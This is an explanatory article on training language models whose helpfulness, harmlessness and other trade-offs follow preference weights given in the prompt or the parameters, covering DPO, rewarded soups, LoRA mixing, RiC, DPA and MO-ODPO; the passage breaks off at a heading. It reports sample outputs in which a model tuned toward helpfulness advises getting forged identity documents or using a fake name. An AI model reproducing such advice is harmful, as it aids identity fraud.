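# Conditioning a language model on preference weights through its prompt or through its parameters

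## What does it mean to give a language model preference weights?

Developers usually train a language model in several stages so that its answers have qualities people want, such as being helpful and harmless. These qualities can conflict, and a model trained towards one fixed compromise gives every user that compromise. Since about 2023, researchers have worked on training a single model that can make different compromises. Whoever runs the model sets how much each quality should count at the time of use, with numbers called preference weights.

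Someone can write the weights into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, or a program can use them to change some of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Both approaches build on the ordinary methods for training a model towards a single quality.

### Training on one objective

An objective is one quality on which developers score a response. Training towards it starts from a base model that can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany, because it extends the pattern of questions. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on the answers.

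People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the next stage uses comparisons. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The standard fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

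Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. This fit doesn't put different reward models on the same scale, so a point from one isn't necessarily worth a point from another, which is a problem when several are used together.

In reinforcement learning the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgment and is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

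$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from its initial distribution. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to that distribution and the less it can change to increase reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO for short. The penalized problem has an exact solution, in which each response's starting probability grows or shrinks with its reward:

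$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can thus put the language model itself where the reward model stood in the comparison formula and train it directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With $s(y)$ standing for the value of $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at response $y$, the loss for one pair is

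$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Minimizing this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. All of these methods are still used in 2026, though Lambert describes them as parts of longer recipes that also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Two objectives and three answers

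With $m$ objectives, each response has a reward vector $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$. The preference weights $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$ are non-negative and sum to one. Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted reward $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r} = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. Answer A has rewards (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.75, 0.75). If the first weight is $w$ and the second is $1-w$, the weighted reward is $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B, and 0.75 for C whatever the weights. C therefore beats A when $w < 0.75$ and beats B when $w > 0.25$. The best answer is B when $w$ is below 0.25, C when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and A when it is above 0.75.

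A model that follows the weights perfectly must switch behaviour twice as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. Its behaviour should not change between the switches, so a request for 40% and a request for 60% should get the same answer.

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other answer dominates, so moving from one of them to an answer that is better on one objective means doing worse on another. A, B and C are all on the front. An answer with rewards (0.7, 0.7) would not be on the front, because C dominates it.

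Maximizing the weighted reward does not always find the whole front. If C instead had rewards (0.45, 0.45), neither A nor B would dominate it, but one of them would have a weighted reward of at least 0.5 at every $w$, so no choice of weights would select C. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call the solutions that a weighted sum can reach "supported". The loss is smaller than it looks, because a model that picks A or B with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C. If a model can mix its behaviours freely, a weighted sum can reach the whole front, but Lee and colleagues call that an idealization for any single set of parameters.

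The units of the rewards matter more in practice. If the first reward model gave scores ten times as large, A would have (10, 0) and C would have (7.5, 0.75). C would then be best only for $w$ between about 0.03 and 0.23, and a user who asked for an even balance would get A. "Equal weights" therefore has a definite meaning only when the rewards are on a common scale.

### Three ways to serve many trade-offs

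The direct approach is to train one model per weight vector. The developer picks the weights, computes the weighted reward and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on it. Researchers often treat the result as the standard that methods using less compute should match. In the toy problem, the best model changes between weights of 0.74 and 0.76 but is the same at 0.3 and 0.7. Nobody knows these thresholds beforehand, so the direct approach needs many runs. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

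Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut this to one run per objective. They trained a separate model on each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged the parameters in the proportions that the weights prescribe:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_m\theta_m.$$

An average of two networks may not work as a network, so the method relies on linear mode connectivity, the hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the separate models' scores. Even if this holds, the averaged model may fall short of the best available trade-off. In the toy problem, averaging a model that always gives A with one that always gives B would guarantee only 0.5 on each objective, whereas C offers 0.75. Rame and colleagues therefore also hypothesized that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front, and they tested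 this by experiment.

With LLaMA-7B and two rewards for summaries, the soups came close to the direct approach. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for the direct approach on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Summaries may be a mild test, however. Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, where chance would give 50%. A summary-quality reward and a faithfulness reward ordered 43.6% of pairs the same way. Helpfulness and harmlessness rewards did so for about 26%, so improving one of those objectives usually worsens the other.

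Rewarded soups involve no training at intermediate weights. The remaining approach, and the subject of everything that follows, trains one conditioned model on many weight vectors at once. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, treat it as learning a continuum of related tasks, one for each setting of the weights. With a fixed drift penalty, the training objective is

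$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the training program draws a weight vector from a distribution $p$, often a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls whether the weights tend to be nearly equal or to heavily favor one objective. The model generates a response under those weights, and the reward models score it on every objective. The program then combines the scores using the same weights and updates the model with the resulting reward.

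This objective only weakly rewards a model for using the weights. If $p$ is uniform in the toy problem and there is no drift penalty, a model that switches correctly scores 0.8125 on average. A model that ignores the weights and always gives C scores 0.75, which is 92% as much. The difference is even smaller if the draws of $p$ cluster near the middle.

The drift penalty also makes the switches gradual. The exact solution above still applies, with the weighted reward in place of $r$. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the probability of A rises from almost zero at $w=0$ to 92% at $w=1$. If $\beta$ is 1, it rises only from 17% to 47%.

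### Two places to put the weights

Prompt-level conditioning puts the desired trade-off in the input text and uses the same parameters for every request. Lee and colleagues add a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their trained model gives answers that resemble the toy problem. With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Other prompt methods, such as rewards-in-context from 2024, give the model target scores for the response instead of weights.

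Parameter-level conditioning changes some of the model's parameters as a function of the weights. Changing all of them would mean storing several complete models, so most methods use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. A language model consists largely of big matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

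$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues argued that so few numbers can be enough because the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix has a simple structure. On GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins at the original model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its usual speed.

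Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, turn this into a control for preference weights. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective its own adapter and mixes the adapters by weight. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the formula for two objectives is

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + w_1 B_1A_1 + w_2 B_2A_2.$$

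It resembles a rewarded soup made of adapters, but a single run trains both adapters under many different mixtures. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead places the weights inside a single adapter.

### A good front and good steerability

Researchers test a conditioned model by running it at a series of weights, often from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and plotting the mean score on each objective. Wang and colleagues describe their two goals for the resulting curve as "pushing out the front" and "stretching out the front".

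Hypervolume mainly captures how far out the front lies. It is the area (or, with more than two objectives, the volume) of score combinations that the model's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on one objective across the tested weights. Steerability is broader than span because it also covers whether scores move reliably in the requested direction. To measure this, Karouzos and Aletras count reversals, which are cases where raising an objective's weight lowers its score. Lee and colleagues average the weighted reward over the tested weights, which penalizes a model for giving answers that suit weights other than the ones requested.

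Four hypothetical models for the toy problem show how these measures can disagree. The figures use eleven weights from 0 to 1 and a reference point of (−0.1, −0.1).

| Model | Hypervolume | Span on each objective | Reversals | Mean weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches correctly at 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Always gives C | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gives A with probability $w$, otherwise B | 0.66 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
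| Switches at the same points, with A and B swapped | 0.77 | 1 | 4 | 0.40 |

The model that always gives C cannot be steered, yet it reaches 94% of the best possible hypervolume. If the reference point is moved to (0, 0), its hypervolume equals the perfect model's. The model that picks between A and B at random responds smoothly to every change of weight but has the worst front of the four. Neither hypervolume nor span can be used to identify the model that does the opposite of what the user asked.

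Real models show the same split. Karouzos and Aletras trained a control version of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, with the weights fixed at (0.5, 0.5), and varied the adapter mixture only at test time. Its hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.820, not far below the full method's 0.874, but its spans were 0.12 and 0.17, compared with 1.93 and 1.98 for the full method. Letting the weights change the model's parameters thus gave almost no control unless the weights had also varied during training.

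The opposite happened on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, in a task that traded off correct answers to maths problems against obedience to formatting instructions. A rival method that routes between separately trained adapters had a wider accuracy span than LambdaMix (0.767 against 0.483) but a lower hypervolume (0.823 against 0.890). Its extra range consisted of settings with lower accuracy.

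## How do reward targets and direction vectors in the prompt work?

Two methods from 2024 put a trade-off between objectives into the prompt. Rewards-in-context (RiC) tells the model what scores its response should reach, while directional preference alignment (DPA) tells it how much a point on each objective is worth. Both fine-tune one language model on responses that reward models have scored, using ordinary next-token training instead of the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, which were computationally demanding and unstable. The numbers in the two kinds of prompt look alike, but their difference in meaning matters, most of all when a user asks for something impossible.

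### Training on responses labelled with their scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *Rewards-in-Context* from reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots. Researchers in that field labelled recordings of good and bad behaviour with the total reward each had earned, trained a model to reproduce the behaviour from the label, and supplied a high label when they wanted good behaviour. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces this approach to work from 2019 on "upside-down reinforcement learning".

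RiC does the same with text. It starts from a dataset of prompts and responses and one reward model for each objective. A program scores every response on every objective and rescales each objective's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It rounds the scores to one decimal place and adds them to the end of the prompt, each after a marker for its objective. If the recorded answer to a question was fairly harmless but not very helpful, the prompt might now end with a harmlessness score of 1.2 and a helpfulness score of −0.4. The developers then fine-tune the language model to predict the recorded answer from the longer prompt:

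$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid x,\, r_1(x,y), \dots, r_m(x,y),\, y_{<i}\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. The loss doesn't weight good answers more than bad ones. Bad answers are useful because the model learns from them what a low-scoring response looks like.

Bayes' rule describes what a perfectly trained model would do. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for actions and vectors of rewards, and for whole responses it becomes

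$$\pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{P(\mathbf{r} \mid x, y)}{P(\mathbf{r} \mid x)}\; \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so $P(\mathbf{r} \mid x, y)$ is 1 for responses that score exactly $\mathbf{r}$ and 0 for the rest. The trained model therefore behaves like a filter on the dataset. If 2% of the answers to a question have the requested scores, it chooses among those 2% in their original proportions.

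A method that only filters its data can't produce anything better than the best example in it. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) makes this point about the robot methods when the requested score occurs in the data. This was a practical problem for Yang and colleagues, because most responses in their conversation dataset had middling scores and few came close to the Pareto front.

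### Adding responses near the Pareto front

RiC's second stage uses the partly trained model to produce the missing examples. The developers draw 20,000 prompts from the training set and attach target scores to each, with the maximum on every objective except one, which gets a random score. The model generates a response to each prompt, and the reward models score it. The developers then add the response to the training data with the scores it actually received, so its label is correct even if it missed its targets.

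Before training on these responses, the developers set a threshold for each objective, here the 70th percentile, and keep only the responses that exceed it on at least one objective. If the scores on two objectives were independent, 51% of responses would pass ($1 - 0.7^2$). A response that is very harmless but useless also passes, so the filter moves the data towards the front without guaranteeing that each response is on it. The developers then add half as many responses from the original dataset, filtered in the same way, and fine-tune for another 4,000 steps after the 20,000 in the first stage.

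Yang and colleagues ran two such rounds for two of their four pairs of text objectives and found the first stage sufficient for the other two. When they removed parts of the procedure, they found that most of the second stage's improvement came from training on generated responses. The filter helped slightly, and the original responses made no significant difference.

### The rule that turns weights into target rewards

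A user of RiC supplies preference weights, but the model was trained to condition only on scores, so the weights must be converted into scores. The simplest rule is linear, with a weight of 0 becoming the lowest score in the objective's range, 0.5 the midpoint, and 1 the highest. Yang and colleagues found that this rule gave worse results than one they derived from an optimization problem.

Let $z_i$ be the target for objective $i$ as a fraction of its range, with 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. In its simplest form, the problem is

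$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_m \ge 0}\; \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1, \qquad p > 1.$$

The sum is larger when targets are high on the objectives that matter to the user, and the constraint represents the conflict between objectives. With two objectives and $p=2$, the allowed targets form a quarter of a disc of radius 1. A target of 1 on one objective then forces the other to 0, and equal targets can be at most 0.71 each.

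The best targets lie on the edge of the allowed region, since otherwise one of them could still rise. To find the point on the edge, subtract $u\,(\sum_i z_i^{\,p} - 1)$ from the sum, where $u$ is a multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each $z_i$ to zero. This gives $w_i = u\,p\,z_i^{\,p-1}$, so $z_i$ is proportional to $w_i^{1/(p-1)}$. The constraint fixes the constant of proportionality:

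$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\big(\sum_j w_j^{\,p/(p-1)}\big)^{1/p}}.$$

The last step converts the fraction into a score that can go in the prompt:

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + \big(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\big)\, z_i.$$

For $p=2$, the formula divides the weights by the length of the weight vector. Suppose a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a weight of 0.2, and both scores range from −4 to 4. The length is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.04} = 0.825$, so the weights become 0.970 and 0.243. The targets are then $-4 + 8 \times 0.970 = 3.8$ for harmlessness and $-4 + 8 \times 0.243 = -2.1$ for helpfulness.

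Yang and colleagues used a different version, $p=\infty$, in their main experiments because it is simpler. The constraint then only caps each fraction separately at 1, and the solution is to ask for the maximum on everything, whatever the weights are. To make the weights matter again, they lowered the cap for any objective whose weight is below $1/m$, which gives $z_i = \min(1, m w_i)$. This part of the rule is a design choice that doesn't follow from the optimization. The three rules can give very different targets for the same weights:

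| Weights | Straight line | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.0, 0.0) | (1.7, 1.7) | (4.0, 4.0) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2.4, −2.4) | (3.8, −2.1) | (4.0, −0.8) |
| (1, 0) | (4.0, −4.0) | (4.0, −4.0) | (4.0, −4.0) |

The first row suggests why the straight line did worse. After rescaling, zero is the dataset's average, so for a user who wants to balance harmlessness and helpfulness, the straight line targets a response that is average on both. The versions with $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ performed about equally well in the experiments, although their targets for each objective are 1.7 and 4, respectively.

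All three rules produce a fraction, and converting it to the score that goes in the prompt requires the range of each reward. A few outliers can set the dataset's highest and lowest scores, so Yang and colleagues instead drew 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and used the largest and smallest, which are usually around 4 and −4. This works if the rescaled scores are roughly normal. If a reward model's scores stopped at 1.5, a fraction of 0.970 should become a target of 1.3, but the sampled range would still give 3.8. Lee and colleagues consider the need for ranges a drawback of RiC. Their own method avoids it by putting the weights themselves in the prompt.

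The derivation also assumes the shape of the constraint. It doesn't measure how much helpfulness a given model must give up for more harmlessness. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) addresses a similar problem with simulated robots that trade speed against energy use. The paper fits the conversion from weights to targets to recorded data, so that the targets match what the robots can achieve.

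### RiC's results in 2024

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. One task used a public dataset of 160,000 conversations, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The other task was summarizing Reddit posts, with two reward models for people's preferences between summaries and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared RiC with rewarded soups and the direct approach, but ran the direct approach at only five weight vectors per pair of objectives because it took so much compute.

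On 2,000 test prompts, RiC's curve of average scores lay outside both baselines' curves for all four pairs of objectives, and RiC took about a tenth of the direct approach's GPU time to train. The direct approach consistently beat the soups. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour weighted equally, RiC had the most balanced scores. RiC also worked on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, although larger models generally did better. It worked on an image generator too, where the competing objectives were beauty and small file size.

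RiC surprisingly beat the direct approach, which optimizes the weighted reward for each weight vector. Part of the reason may be that RiC began from the base model, while both baselines began from a model that had already been supervised fine-tuned on preferred responses. In the summary task, this fine-tuning had made the model less faithful to the posts, and reinforcement learning didn't fully restore its faithfulness. Yang and colleagues suggest that RiC won there because it kept the base model's strengths. The comparison therefore tests two training recipes as well as two ways of handling weights.

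RiC failed when the objectives were too similar. Yang and colleagues tried it with two general-purpose reward models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and with the length and reading difficulty of summaries, which had a correlation of 0.35. Neither pair produced a clear front. The researchers suspected the model had learned that the two scores rise together and then attended to only one.

The sample responses include a conversation in which a user wants to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model recommends getting a fake driver's licence, social security card and birth certificate. With equal weights, it gives general advice about job applications and proof of identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says it doesn't understand and asks what a fake identity is. This isn't a good refusal, but it fits the last row of the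 table, where the prompt specifies the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score.

Later results are less favourable to RiC. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues retrained RiC on Llama-2-7B as a baseline, and their own model had a better front on the assistant tasks. RiC's front also collapsed when they rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training.

### Choosing responses by direction

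Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *Conditioned Language Policy*, developed DPA in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. They wanted to fix a common problem: training models for helpfulness often makes their answers longer. DPA allows negative weights so that a user who wants a helpful, short answer can penalize length.

DPA begins with a reward model that scores several qualities at once. The developers added a layer with ten outputs to Mistral-7B, an open model, and trained it to predict absolute ratings by minimizing the squared error. The ratings came from two datasets. In HelpSteer, people rated 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 for qualities including helpfulness and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The developers rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 100 and defined helpfulness as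 the average of the UltraFeedback ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The user's trade-off is a direction vector $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, v_2)$ with $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$. The score of a response is its dot product with the direction:

$$R = \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{r} = v_1 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \cdot \text{verbosity}.$$

During training, the program draws the vector's angle uniformly between 0° and −45°. At 0° the direction is (1, 0) and only helpfulness counts. At −45° it is (0.71, −0.71), and an extra point of verbosity lowers the reward as much as an extra point of helpfulness raises it. The developers left out positive weights on verbosity because helpful answers already tend to be long.

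Take the direction (0.8, −0.6), which lies at about −37°, and two candidate answers. The first has a helpfulness of 80 and a verbosity of 70. The second is less thorough and much shorter, with scores of 70 and 40. Their dot products are

$$0.8 \times 80 - 0.6 \times 70 = 22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 70 - 0.6 \times 40 = 32,$$

so the short answer wins. At this direction, each point of verbosity costs as much as 0.75 points of helpfulness are worth. The short answer gives up 10 points of helpfulness to save 30 points of verbosity, which is worth it when the exchange rate is above one third. The choice therefore changes at an angle of about −18°. A user who asks for (1, 0) gets the long answer.

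Each round of training repeats this choice on a large scale. For every prompt, the program draws five directions, and the current model generates 16 responses for each direction. The reward model scores the responses, and the program keeps only the one with the highest dot product for each direction. The developers then fine-tune the model on these responses, with the direction in the system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message. The model card on Hugging Face gives the wording of this prompt, which for the example above would tell the model to maximize a "weighted rating" equal to helpfulness times 80 plus verbosity times −60.

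The first round needs a model that can already produce varied responses. For this, Wang and colleagues used SteerLM, a 2023 method that, like RiC, puts target scores in the prompt. They generated 80 responses per prompt for many combinations of scores. They ran four rounds, alternating between two halves of the prompts to stop the model from memorizing its own answers. Each round started from the same fine-tuned model, so only the training responses improved between rounds. Original responses made up about 15% of each round's training data, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew.

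The selection step pushes the model to use the direction. If the same 16 responses were candidates for (1, 0) and for (0.8, −0.6), the selected responses would often differ, and the model could predict them only from the numbers in the prompt. RiC's training has no such step, because it labels each response with its own scores and never compares it with another response.

### DPA's results in 2024

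Wang and colleagues compared DPA with three other models based on Mistral-7B, namely the fine-tuned model from which DPA started, a SteerLM model, and Zephyr-β, which was trained with DPO from that same fine-tuned model. They used 2,000 held-out prompts and 10 directions, with two responses for each pair of prompt and direction. DPA's Pareto front dominated all three models after the first round, and each later round moved it further out.

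Wang and colleagues used the same reward model to select DPA's training responses and to produce these test scores, which gave DPA an advantage over Zephyr-β. They also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4-turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo's own. On this test, DPA did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo judges answers differently from their reward model. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence of quality, and it shows that users could gain control over length without losing much helpfulness.

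*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses DPA's Mistral-7B reward model to score a newer method for balancing helpfulness and verbosity, the same trade-off that DPA addresses.

### Asking for a score and stating a priority

A target reward describes the response the user wants, while a direction vector, like preference weights, describes how to choose between responses. If brevity replaces verbosity as an objective, the direction (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and dividing each number by their sum gives preference weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which response scores highest, so giving the direction vector unit length is only a convention.

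If a reward target is achievable but too low, a model that follows it can give a worse answer than one that follows priorities. Suppose we add an answer D, with rewards (0.3, 0.3), to the toy problem with answers A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.75, 0.75). A model that follows targets perfectly gives D when the prompt asks for (0.3, 0.3), although C is better on both objectives. A model that follows priorities never gives D, because C has a higher weighted reward at every setting of the weights.

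Now suppose the target in the prompt is (1, 1), which none of the four answers reaches. In the formula from Bayes' rule, $P(\mathbf{r} \mid x)$ is zero, and so is $P(\mathbf{r} \mid x, y)$ for every answer, so the formula divides zero by zero and doesn't define any behaviour. The training loss doesn't reward closeness to the target either, so it doesn't ensure that the model gives C, the closest answer. Two models could fit the training data equally well and respond to (1, 1) in completely different ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a request far above anything in the data as extrapolation, which the training objective doesn't constrain. If the prompt gave equal weights instead of a target, the answer would clearly be C.

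RiC makes such requests routinely. For equal weights, its main rule sets both targets to 4. If the two scores were independent and normal, about one response in a billion would reach that, and even fewer would when the objectives conflict, as harmlessness and helpfulness usually do. Yet RiC produced good fronts with this rule, so the model must have extrapolated sensibly on average. Zhu and colleagues warn that asking for the maximum on all competing objectives takes a model outside its training data, but in some of their robot tests the models followed targets somewhat above anything in the data. Extrapolation often works, but a developer has to check it by experiment each time.

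Better ranges or a learned conversion rule would only partly help, because the scores a response can reach together depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Both scores may be easy to reach for a question with a one-word answer, but a useful summary of a play needs more words. A rule based only on the weights sets the same targets for both prompts. Yang and colleagues listed context-dependent adjustments as future work.

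A direction avoids this problem because some available response always has the highest dot product. Wang and colleagues call this a "feasibility guarantee", but it guarantees only that a best response exists for every prompt, and the model may still fail to find it. Training covered only angles from 0° to −45°, so the model must again extrapolate for directions outside that range.

Work on robots and games showed that targets also work poorly when luck affects the outcome. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, and another earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a score of 10 contains the gamble, so a model given a target of 10 will always gamble, although the safe action earns five times as much on average. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) found that conditioning on a target selects nearly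 optimal behaviour only under strict conditions. This problem mostly doesn't arise for a single written answer, because the reward model's score depends only on the text. It could return in a long conversation, where the score also depends on what the user says next.

Targets do have one advantage: they let the user specify a level. In the earlier variant of the toy problem where C has rewards (0.45, 0.45), no preference weights select C, but a target of (0.45, 0.45) does. Someone who needs a fixed reading level, or a harmlessness score above some minimum, can ask for it directly instead of trying different weights until the scores are right. However, models don't reach such levels reliably. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured how closely language models met requests about properties such as reading level and text length. Even strong models changed properties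 that users hadn't asked them to change. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate, but these side effects remained.

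## How is a model trained to follow the weights themselves when they are in the prompt?

Three methods from 2025 and 2026, MO-ODPO, MOC and MAESTRO, put the preference weights in the prompt. All three evaluate each response using the weights in its prompt, but they use the result to update the model in different ways.

### Ranking pairs of responses

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to changing weights with a method called multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). "Online" means that the current model generates the responses that the loss compares, whereas the original DPO used a fixed dataset of pairs. The input is a short system instruction, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", followed by the user's prompt.

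In each training step, the program draws weights, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them into the instruction. The model then generates two responses. Reward models, given the user's prompt but not the weights, score both responses on every objective. The program computes each response's weighted reward and labels the response with the higher reward as preferred.

Suppose the first response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.54. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the second wins by 0.66 to 0.40. The label changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.57. The program then applies the DPO loss to the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, with the weights included in the prompt:

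$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big),\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})}.$$

Over many training steps, the same kind of response is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, and the model can predict which only from the weights in the prompt.

The loss depends on which response won but not on the margin. Lee and colleagues point out two consequences. First, if one response is better on both objectives, it wins at every weight, so the pair gives the model no information about how to follow the weights. A starting model whose responses rarely trade one objective for the other will therefore produce few useful pairs. Second, if one reward varies much more than the other, it determines almost every label. Gupta and colleagues dealt with this problem by rescaling all rewards to roughly 0 to 1.

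Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. One task used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives. The other used Reddit summaries, with one reward for overall quality and one for factual consistency, which favoured concise summaries. On both tasks, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of RiC, rewarded soups and a model that had the same weights in its prompt but was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Soups made from online DPO models reached higher scores at the extremes, but with worse trade-offs. They also trained separate online DPO models for five fixed weight vectors, which did about as well as MO-ODPO but took 2.5 times as much computation.

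These scores came from the same reward models that trained MO-ODPO, so Gupta and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judge 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO had a higher win rate than every baseline, by 3 to 15%. Part of its lead in reward came from writing longer answers. With a penalty for length, its front was still ahead of the others but much closer to them. Each result comes from a single training run.

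Gupta and colleagues also tried the fake-identity request that Yang and colleagues had used. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks. With a weight of 0.2, it refused and mentioned fines and prison. At the higher weight, RiC suggested a new résumé with a fake name and address, and added a warning. MO-ODPO's answer at that weight is better for most purposes, but it doesn't obviously follow a request for 80% helpfulness more closely than RiC's does.

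Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide fronts. They trained MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B with low-rank adapters, and the fronts stayed collapsed even after four passes through the data. They limit this result to their own setup, because Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model. The result is consistent with their point about starting models that don't already trade one objective for the other.

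### Scoring each response with the weighted reward

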